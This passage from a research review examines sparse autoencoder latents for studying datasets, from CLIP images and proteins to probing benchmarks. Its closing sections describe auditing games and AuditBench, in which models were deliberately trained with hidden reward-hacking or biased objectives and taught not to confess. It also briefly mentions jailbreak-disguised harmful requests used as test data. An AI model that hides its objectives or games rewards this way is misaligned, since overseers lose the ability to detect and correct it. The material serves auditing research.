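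The researchers trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for a large collection of web images, without using any captions or class labels. They then named the latents without looking at a single image. Each latent's decoder column is a direction in the space that CLIP's images and words share, so one can simply look for the nearest word:

$$s_i = \arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}}\ \cos\big(p_i,\ T(v)\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$, and $T(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the word $v$. The vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ contains the 20,000 most common English words. The cosine measures how similar two directions are, and is 1 if they are the same.

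Naming latents with CLIP takes less computation than having a language model write labels, and it works because CLIP has already learned from captions which words go with which images. The same method isn't available for an ordinary language model's activations or for proteins. The names describe what a latent adds to the reconstruction, which may differ from what makes it fire, so they still need to be checked against images.

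Many of the names are good. The "asleep" latent fires on sleeping animals of different species in four separate image collections. In a user study, people who looked at the images that most strongly activated each latent found SAE latents considerably more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and their names more accurate. A low cosine was a useful warning sign, because latents far from any word were often hard to interpret.

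A latent's name depends heavily on the vocabulary it is chosen from. Two latents got the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two terms to the vocabulary, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of these kinds. Someone checking a dataset could easily take the name "prague" as evidence that many of the photos came from there.

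If a list of concepts already exists, the SAE may not be the best tool. On photos that people had tagged with attributes, the latents' tags had a Jaccard overlap of 18.3% with the human tags. Using CLIP directly to match attributes to each photo gave 22.0%.

The named latents can also help repair a shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, every water bird in the training photos has water behind it and every land bird has land, while the test photos mix them. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used only five latents per class, then removed the ones that had nothing to do with birds:

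| Test photos | Before | Only bird latents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% |
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% |

The improvement is large, but water birds on land remain about 20 points behind water birds on water, so removing the latents didn't fully remove the shortcut. Researchers also knew about the backgrounds in advance, so this tests whether latents can help fix a known problem rather than find a new one.

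### Choosing which images to train on

Latents can be useful even when nobody reads their labels. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, use them to speed up training by choosing a different part of the dataset for each epoch, which is normally one pass through all the data. They train an SAE on CLIP vectors of the dataset and count how many images activate each latent. Every image then gets two scores:

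$$\mathrm{Rep}(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\mathbb{1}(a_{ij} > 0)}{c_j}, \qquad \mathrm{Div}(i) = \sum_{j:\,a_{ij} > 0} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

The value of latent $j$ on image $i$ is $a_{ij}$. The first score adds up the common latents (the set $\mathcal{F}$) that fire on the image, weighting each by $1/c_j$, where $c_j$ is the number of classes in which that latent ever fires. A latent for grass that fires in 50 classes therefore adds only 0.02. The second score gives rare latents more weight by using $1/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of images that activate latent $j$. A latent that fires on ten images adds 0.1, and one that fires on 5,000 adds 0.0002.

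The image's final score in epoch $t$ combines the two and subtracts a penalty for past use:

$$H(i,t) = \alpha(t)\,\mathrm{Rep}(i) + (1 - \alpha(t))\,\mathrm{Div}(i) - \lambda \log(1 + u_i)$$

The weight $\alpha(t)$ starts high and falls during training, so the model sees typical images first and unusual ones later. The penalty grows with $u_i$, the number of times the method has chosen the image, so that a few high-scoring images don't dominate. For example, if the scores before the penalty never differ by more than 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, an image chosen seven times can't rank above one that has never been chosen.

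Zhou and colleagues report that models trained this way match or exceed the accuracy of models trained on all the data, and train more than twice as fast. They tested the method on four image datasets and one text dataset. But simpler methods also do quite well. On CIFAR-10, training on a new random 70% of the images in each epoch came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy from training on all of them.

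Selecting images requires class labels here, even though the SAE doesn't. The labels determine the weights in the first score, and the method takes equal numbers of images from each class. Rewarding rare latents also risks selecting corrupted or misplaced images, since these may activate latents that hardly any other image does. An auditor could look for such images before training by sorting the dataset by the second score and checking the top of the list.

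### Concepts in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string in which each letter stands for one of about 20 types. Protein language models learn to fill in missing letters, much as some text models fill in missing words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2. This version has six layers with activations of 320 numbers, and they gave each layer a dictionary of 10,240 latents. The latents activate at positions in the chain, just as token-level latents activate on words.

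Biology has an advantage over most text collections because curators have spent decades recording what parts of proteins do. Simon and Zou compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed annotations. The concepts include binding sites, where a protein attaches to another molecule, and domains, which are larger sections with their own structure or function.

Ordinary recall would have been misleading because many latents are far more specific than the annotations. One latent fires on only two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 even though its precision is perfect. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the latent fires correctly anywhere inside it, which raises this latent's recall to 1.

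With this measure, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. The counts of matches exaggerate the difference, because each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons. As shares, they are about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons. The wider range of concepts is more impressive, although it also partly reflects the larger number of latents.

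Counting a whole domain as found after one correct position is lenient, but a control experiment suggests that this rule didn't create the matches. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched any of the biological concepts, though hundreds still responded to particular types of amino acid. So an SAE can pick up simple properties of its input even from a model with shuffled weights, but finding the more complex concepts depends on what the model has learned.

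Fewer than a fifth of latents across the layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept. To describe the others, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare proteins that activated a latent to different degrees. Claude then used its descriptions of a sample of 1,200 latents to predict their activations on other proteins, and the median correlation with the actual activations was 0.72. Claude also saw database information about those proteins, so the method would probably work less well for proteins that nobody has studied.

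### Missing entries in a protein database

Simon and Zou then looked at "false positives", places where a latent fired strongly but Swiss-Prot had no matching annotation. This is the same search as the one for mislabeled grammatical sentences in CoLA, but it should work better here because a missing annotation often means only that nobody has recorded the property, whereas someone judged every CoLA sentence.

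One latent fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation. In the remaining protein, the region around the activation looked very similar to the matching regions in the annotated proteins. Simon and Zou then checked InterPro, a separate resource that combines predictions from several protein databases, and found that it listed a Nudix motif for this protein.

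A second latent led to a protein that lacked an annotation for peptidase S1, a domain found in enzymes that cut other proteins. InterPro again confirmed that the domain was there. A third latent suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, by analogy with one annotated protein. Nobody has confirmed those sites, and Simon and Zou say the sites need more work.

The check is better than the vote on CoLA, because InterPro played no part in training the SAE or choosing the latents. But the check confirmed only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, not that the latent marked the right position. InterPro's entries are also mostly computer predictions themselves. The paper describes only a few examples, too few to support its statement that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations. Supporting that would require checking a random sample of the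 false positives.

InterPro already listed both properties, so an SAE wasn't the only way to find them. Reviewers on PREreview, a website for public reviews of preprints, asked why the first protein had no annotation and whether BLAST would have found the missing property. BLAST is a standard tool that searches for proteins with similar sequences, whose annotations a biologist can compare. The latents would be most useful where such a search finds nothing, but neither confirmed example is known to be one of those cases.

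In a later, larger study, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) compared latents with more than 20 sources of annotations and automatically found at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by their three-dimensional structure. They also checked whether the parts of proteins that activate a latent have similar shapes. Similar shapes would be stronger evidence than a matching description, because information about shape comes from outside the SAE.

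Silberg and colleagues then turned to proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, most of which nobody has studied. Of the 10,240 latents, 615 consistently picked out similar structures in these proteins, which let them match at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones with known properties. The other 94% of latents weren't this consistent, so a biologist would need to filter the dictionary before using it for annotation.

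Latents have also suggested hypotheses about how proteins work. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied an SAE to a model trained to predict how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some latents associated with high stability matched known causes, such as disulfide bonds, which link distant parts of the chain. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. Experts had to interpret these latents by hand. A correlation with stability also doesn't show that an amino acid causes it. A laboratory could test for causation by replacing the amino acid and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

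## Does weak accuracy as a classifier count against latents?

In the protein studies, a latent only had to point to a possible missing annotation, which the researchers then checked elsewhere. Researchers have also used latents to predict given labels. Latents are mostly less accurate at this than ordinary probes, which has made many researchers less enthusiastic about SAEs. It is less clear that these results should discourage someone who wants to search a dataset for problems.

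### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 two-way classification tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B over the texts and trained probes on the last token of each. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean values differed most between the classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network.

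To avoid rewarding SAE probes for lucky test scores, the researchers asked a practical question. Suppose someone already has the five standard methods. Does it help to add SAE probes? They call this test the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow:

1. Train every available method and measure its AUC on validation data.
2. Choose the method with the highest validation AUC, and record its AUC on the test data.
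3. Do this once with only the standard methods, and once with the SAE probes added.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

If $P$ is the set of standard methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(p^*_{P \cup S}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(p^*_{P}), \qquad p^*_Q = \arg\max_{p \in Q} \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{val}}(p)$$

For example, suppose logistic regression is the best standard method, with an AUC of 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in testing, and an SAE probe has 0.91 in validation and 0.87 in testing. Someone with access to the SAE probe would choose it for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 in test AUC. If the SAE probe had scored 0.88 in validation, nobody would have chosen it, and the gain would be zero.

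With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. An ordinary probe needs little help when it has that much data, so the researchers also tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
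| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Flipped labels | 0% to 50% of training labels wrong | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

They could use the quiver only for the first two. For the other two, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with flipped labels, or without the shift, predicts test performance poorly.

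A drawback of the quiver is that each extra SAE probe is another chance for one to score best in validation by luck and then do worse in testing. The researchers acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the baseline still did better, even though they had given the SAE probes a small advantage by using test scores to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use. Newer types of SAE did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

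One of the latents failed because its response depends on the language of the text. This latent, for the phrase "living room", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. An auditor who used this latent to compare an English collection with a French one could wrongly conclude that only the English texts mention living rooms.

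### Using every token

Anthropic's study of dangerous biology requests had found a slight advantage for classifiers built on latents. That study used each latent's maximum over all tokens, as in tagging, while the 113-task study used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested the maximum over all tokens. With this method, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token.

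But the SAE probes could now use the whole text, and the baselines still had only its last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the whole text by taking the maximum of each number in the raw activation, which works poorly because a single one of these numbers seldom means anything. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

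Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe detects at each token. When this baseline was included and both SAE and baseline methods could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper mentions 60. So the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is about five tasks, too few to measure the win rate precisely. The drop still shows how easily a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage.

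### Harmful requests with new disguises

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task, recognising requests with harmful intent, in more depth. They thought a probe on a few latents would do better on unfamiliar data because it would have less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

To test this, they added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a chatbot into complying, to some harmful requests. They also wrote harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as asking how many words it has. The training set had 4,046 examples. The 3,850 new test examples came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as asking for the text to be repeated in capitals.

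An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAE on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On familiar test data, this probe's AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. On the new data, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAE. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests.

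As the researchers acknowledge, this comparison gives SAEs no credit for the data cleaning described earlier, which presumably helped the ordinary probes too.

After this project and several negative results from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. It was more concerned by how few convincing successes there were after so much investment than by any single failure. It planned to keep SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring puzzling behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from breaking models down into components and towards present-day safety work. The reasons given include less readable model reasoning and recent incidents of misbehaviour, so the shift is weak evidence about whether latents are useful for studying data.

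### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, argued in a discussion of DeepMind's results that they are a less direct test of SAEs than they seem. The experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts.

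A probe on latents might classify poorly even if the dictionary were perfect. The dictionary would contain a latent for question marks as well as one for violence, and nothing in the biased data would keep a probe from relying on the first. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues list both explanations, along with some that fault the SAE, such as missing or badly learned latents. Their evidence doesn't show which explanations are right, but the information lost in the reconstruction suggests that the SAE was at least part of the problem.

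Marks thinks it would be fairer to test SAEs by having a person read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones. SHIFT did this for the biographies of nurses and professors, but deleting gendered words worked about as well. A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't.

### Concepts as inputs or outputs

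Peng and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that SAEs have lost to other methods on tasks where the researcher supplies the concept. In concept detection, for example, the researcher might ask whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In steering, the aim is to make a model mention a given subject, and in unlearning, it is to make the model forget one. Hypothesis generation is different because the method has to find the concept. A researcher might ask what makes people click on headlines, and the method has to come up with "surprise".

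They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand. The concept itself can be familiar, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

The negative results they cite go beyond the 113 tasks. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well methods detect 500 concepts in synthetic texts, and four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, beat the SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered models better than changing a latent did. All of these methods need someone to name the concept first.

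### What gets lost in a reconstruction

Peng and colleagues also explain why a probe on raw activations has an advantage. An SAE calculates its latents $z$ from the activation $x$ alone, and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the latents. Neither step can add information about a concept $C$ that $x$ lacked:

$$I(C;\hat{x}) \le I(C;z) \le I(C;x)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A classifier on the latents can't recover information the SAE leaves out, but a probe on $x$ can still use it.

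The inequality limits what an ideal classifier could do, but latents could still beat a linear probe, even though they contain no more information than the activation. Suppose an activation is a single number $x$, and a concept is present when $x$ is 3 or −3 and absent when it is 0. A linear probe can only rank the texts from low to high or from high to low, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Two latents, ReLU($x$ − 1) and ReLU(−$x$ − 1), would separate the two cases, because their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The experiments show that latents rarely beat linear probes in practice, which doesn't follow from the inequality alone.

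For generating hypotheses, a latent doesn't need to identify every text with the concept. It only needs to rank high enough for someone to read a few of those texts. Suppose a concept occurs in a share $c_A$ of one dataset and $c_B$ of another. The latent fires in a share $s$ of the texts with the concept and, by mistake, in a share $u$ of those without it. The difference in its firing frequency is then

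$$(s - u)(c_A - c_B) = (2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1)(c_A - c_B)$$

where AUC measures how well the 0-or-1 tag identifies the concept. If $s$ is 50% and $u$ is 2%, the AUC is 0.74, which is poor for a classifier. If the concept occurs in 30% of one dataset and 10% of the other, the latent fires in 16.4% and 6.8% of texts. The true difference of 20 points has shrunk to 9.6. But with 1,000 texts in each dataset, that is still nearly seven standard errors, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 latents.

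Once someone has named the concept, a language model can search the texts for it directly, and the latent is no longer needed. Peng and colleagues stress this step because it catches many of the latent's errors. For instance, it would reveal that the French texts do mention living rooms. The formula above assumes that the latent is equally reliable in both datasets, which was not true in that example.

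However, checking can't recover a concept that the search never listed. A true difference of 3 points would shrink to 1.4, too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the search will probably miss it, however common the concept is. So poor accuracy does count against a discovery tool, but mostly because it causes missed findings, since later checks can catch false ones.

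### Does the distinction fit all the results?

The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't fit the results perfectly. Peng and colleagues themselves mention some positive results on known concepts, including steering with more carefully chosen latents and removing concepts from image generators. In Jiang and colleagues' document search, the user also supplies the concept, as a query, yet latents beat the best competing method on three of six collections.

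Logistic regression can also work for discovery. It found both the suspicious CoLA labels and the punctuation shortcut, though Peng and colleagues' summary of the 113-task study covers only the classification results. In both cases, the dataset already had labels, so a classifier could learn the difference between the classes, and a researcher could then work out what it had learned. This approach doesn't help someone with unlabelled text.

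Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and is not sure interpretability is useful for discovering shortcuts at all. Marks sees more promise in cases like the one SHIFT was designed for, where researchers already know about a shortcut but have no labelled examples to isolate it. The concept is an input in such cases, but a probe for it would be hard to train without those examples.

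The availability of labels therefore seems to explain the results at least as well as whether the concept is known. All 113 tasks came with labels, and an ordinary probe is hard to beat when it has enough of them. However, a language model can judge whether a text contains a named concept without labels, and Wu and colleagues found that this also beat the SAE. Checking thousands of concepts this way takes a lot of compute. Reading 10,000 documents of 500 tokens takes 5 million tokens per concept, or about 330 billion for a dictionary of 65,536 latents, while an SAE produces all of its tags in one pass.

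### Were the rivals in discovery tasks as strong?

Discovery with latents has been tested less thoroughly than classification. Nobody has run a discovery test on close to the 113 datasets used to test classification, and most of the favourable comparisons come from the people who developed the SAE method being tested. Two of the methods compared with HypotheSAEs used only part of the larger datasets, and Jiang and colleagues' clustering baseline often performed nearly as well as their SAE.

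Kantamneni and colleagues report that their early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold up once they tried proper baselines. The same could happen to some of the discovery results. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Marks gave the example of an auditing game, in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Semantic search of the training data was a good baseline there.

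Some results do resemble the quiver test, because they come from checking whether latents add anything to what a rival has found. Most of WIMHF's properties passed such a test against Inverse Constitutional AI, and so did the significant headline hypotheses against the marketing researchers' hypotheses. These results are better evidence for latents than a count of findings, since a method can produce a long list of findings that others would also have produced.

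### Could a language model just read the data?

A language model can often find obvious patterns in small datasets, as GPT-5 did with film genres. Language models did worse on the rare planted combinations, where they had to read the texts in batches.

A cheap model could also read one document at a time instead of in batches and list the properties it notices, and a program could then count them. For the 10,000 documents above, this would take about 5 million tokens of reading, plus the tokens needed to write the lists. The SAE would then no longer be the only method that counts across the whole collection. None of the comparisons described so far includes exactly this method.

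Such a method could miss some dataset problems, because a model that reads a single document mentions what is remarkable about it, while a dataset problem can consist of something unremarkable that happens too often. Few readers would note that a text ends in a full stop, or that a maths answer closes with a polite phrase, but an SAE records such things whether or not they seem interesting. The model might also describe the same property in different words each time, so someone would have to merge the descriptions before counting them, a step that an SAE's fixed dictionary avoids.

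A language model can also describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn an activation into a description and a second to rebuild the activation from it. Like an SAE, this needs no labels. Agents with these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But each description covers what one model represents at a particular moment, and using the method on a dataset would raise the same problem of merging and counting free text.

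### Could neurons replace the dictionary?

An SAE takes time and money to train, but every open language model already has neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, based on figures from inneratom-ai, so it contains as many potential tags as a large SAE. If neurons are as easy to interpret as some researchers now think, an auditor might not need an SAE.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron could supply two tags. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

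Weak activations are a bigger problem for tagging with neurons than with latents. Most latents are exactly zero on most tokens, so "above zero" is a usable rule. Neurons in modern language models are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. This might look like a natural cutoff, but suppose a neuron passes the upper one on 3% of tokens, independently of each other. The chance that it passes at least once in a document of 500 tokens is

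$$1 - 0.97^{500} \approx 0.9999998$$

Nearly every document would get nearly every tag. Real activations cluster in certain texts, which would help, but the threshold would still have to be much stricter. If a neuron passed the threshold on one token in 10,000, about 5% of such documents would get the tag. A strict threshold would also exclude most of the weak activations that make a neuron's meaning less clear.

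What a neuron responds to can also differ from what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" to a model's output both in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its role in the model is easy to state, but as a tag it would group texts about computer security with texts about the Bible. Its automatic description, which covers when it activates, doesn't mention John.

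*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the best evidence that neurons can work as detectors. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples, using the neurons' descriptions, strongly activating passages and effects on the output. These neurons were generally better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labels. SAE latents show much the same pattern.

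However, harmful text is a known concept, and their other tests concern steering and auditing models. Someone could test whether neurons could replace latents for studying data by repeating the search of Tulu-3's training examples with neurons from the same reader model and checking whether "I hope it is correct" still turns up.

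## How can a discovery tool be tested?

Repeating the Tulu-3 search with neurons would show whether neurons can find one problem that latents have already found. It wouldn't show how many other problems each method misses, because nobody has a complete list of that dataset's problems. This makes discovery harder to score than classification, where every example has a known answer.

### Seven possible measures

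One test is to plant problems in a dataset and count how many the tool finds, as Jiang and colleagues did with their emoji-filled Croatian texts. This gives a clear score, but planted patterns may be easier to find than natural ones, and a researcher who knows the answer may recognise it in a list where others would miss it.

On ordinary data, testers can instead calculate the share of a tool's hypotheses that are also true of new texts. This measures reliability, but a tool could get a perfect score by listing only what everyone knows, such as that programming questions contain code.

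The size of the confirmed effect helps exclude trivial differences, but a large effect isn't necessarily important. The biggest gap between chatbots in Jiang and colleagues' comparisons was Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of opening with phrases like "Of course!". A few dozen leaked passwords in a million documents would matter more, even though they would barely change any frequency.

A tool's running cost can be misleading too, because someone has to check its hypotheses. If a search costs $S$ and produces $n$ hypotheses, each of which costs $c$ to check, and $m$ of them turn out to be true, then

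$$\text{cost per confirmed finding} = \frac{S + nc}{m}$$

Suppose one tool costs $1 to run and lists 60 hypotheses, another costs $10 and lists 20, and each list contains five true ones. If checking each hypothesis costs $1, the total cost per true hypothesis is $12.20 with the first tool and $6 with the second. This measure counts all findings as equally valuable and leaves out problems that neither tool found.

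Experts can judge whether a finding is new, but many things sound obvious once someone has said them, so it helps to ask the experts for their own list before showing them the tool's findings. Their ratings may also disagree with other tests. In the Diplomacy study, the developers gave their highest ratings to the kind of hypothesis that had helped the LLM judge least.

Another test is to repair the data, retrain the model and see whether it improves, as Movva and colleagues did with the LMArena votes. This shows whether the finding was useful, but not whether the tool was needed to make it.

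The test closest to real use is whether people with the tool find more than people without it. But the result also depends on the interface and on the participants' training and skill, so the study needs many participants.

### Would another method have found it?

A tool can do well on most of these measures and still be unnecessary. Under a stricter standard, a finding counts in a method's favour only if a reasonable alternative, given equal time, would have missed it. Several findings described earlier look weaker by this standard. For example, logistic regression also found the suspicious CoLA labels.

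A single success story can't show that a method meets the standard. Let $p_i$ be the probability that someone using the tool finds problem $i$ in a fixed time, and $q_i$ the probability for someone using the alternative. Over $n$ problems, the tool's average advantage is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i)$$

A success shows that $p_i$ is above zero for one problem and gives no information about $q_i$. Success stories are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish cases where their tool found nothing.

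Auditors need equal time with and without the tool, because more time with the old method also improves their chances. If an auditor has a 30% chance of finding a problem in an hour, two independent hours give a chance of 1 − 0.7² = 51%. A tool that adds an hour to the audit therefore has to raise the chance above 51%.

The standard can also be too harsh. Once we know that full stops are the problem, we can easily suggest counting final characters, so a fair comparison should include only alternatives that someone chose before knowing the answer. A tool that finds the same problems as other methods in a tenth of the time is also valuable.

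### A trial with hidden flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a trial that could serve as a template, although it didn't involve SAEs. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Each copy either underestimated the risk for a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or contained an implausible jump, for example at a certain age. The researchers mixed these 24 copies with the eight clean models.

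GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times. It could see only the model's predictions, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang had set the scoring rules in advance, and a program applied them. Before the first run, they noticed that error messages from the auditor's tool exposed the code that added the flaw, so they changed the messages to keep the audit blind.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. This result needs a comparison, because a script that Liu and Yang wrote for the same task found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage, since they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for.

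Of the language model's 1,089 checkable reports of problems, 60% failed a check that the researchers had specified beforehand. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model's predictions. 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't there.

The trial also shows why the share of confirmed hypotheses is hard to compare between methods. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the stroke study later. A simple regression scan had 28% of its candidates confirmed, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After Liu and Yang filtered both lists using the training data, 33% of the language model's candidates and 30% of the scan's were confirmed.

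A similar trial for latents could work like this:

1. One team plants wrong labels, shortcuts and odd correlations in copies of real datasets, and leaves other copies unchanged.
2. Independent reviewers confirm that the planted flaws are real problems.
3. The organisers randomly assign auditors to SAE tags or to an alternative, such as text embeddings, word counts, or a language model that reads one document at a time.
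4. All auditors get the same time and computing budget, and may submit the same number of reports.
5. Scorers who don't know which method produced a report compare it with the answer key, using rules written in advance.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models notice flaws in machine learning experiments. It sensibly has reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one before they learn what the flaw was. They then judge whether the flaw was fair and consequential.

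Real datasets also contain flaws that nobody planted, so the scorers would have to investigate reports that aren't in the answer key before calling them false alarms. The trial would need about 93 independent attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 50% at the usual significance threshold.

### The 2025 auditing game

The nearest existing tests involve finding hidden behaviours in models rather than flaws in datasets. One is the auditing game Marks cited, which he ran with Treutlein and colleagues in 2025. The model in the game had a reward-hacking objective and had learned to conceal it. Three of four human teams detected the objective without knowing in advance what it was.

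Four attempts are too few to show which tools determined the outcome, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addresses both problems by having AI agents play the game many times. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and analyse its training data. One agent working alone solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

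Much of that gain could come from trying more often. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success and one success were enough, four attempts would succeed 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43% of the time. The rates may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents and to test them.

Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were both key to winning. In one investigation, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests. Because semantic search is such a good baseline here, the result most clearly supports using SAEs when auditors can see a model's activations but not its training data.

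### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, by one of two methods.

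The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every target. These are some of the success rates:

| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
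| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. SAEs helped little on any type of target. The SAE tool ran the target on 50 general prompts and listed the labels of the strongest latents, after a language model removed the ones that seemed syntactic or incoherent.

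SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. With one of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which listed latents for AI governance and regulation. But three other tools did better, leading to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The SAE result is also less persuasive because the model was one of twelve that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filter for the SAE's output.

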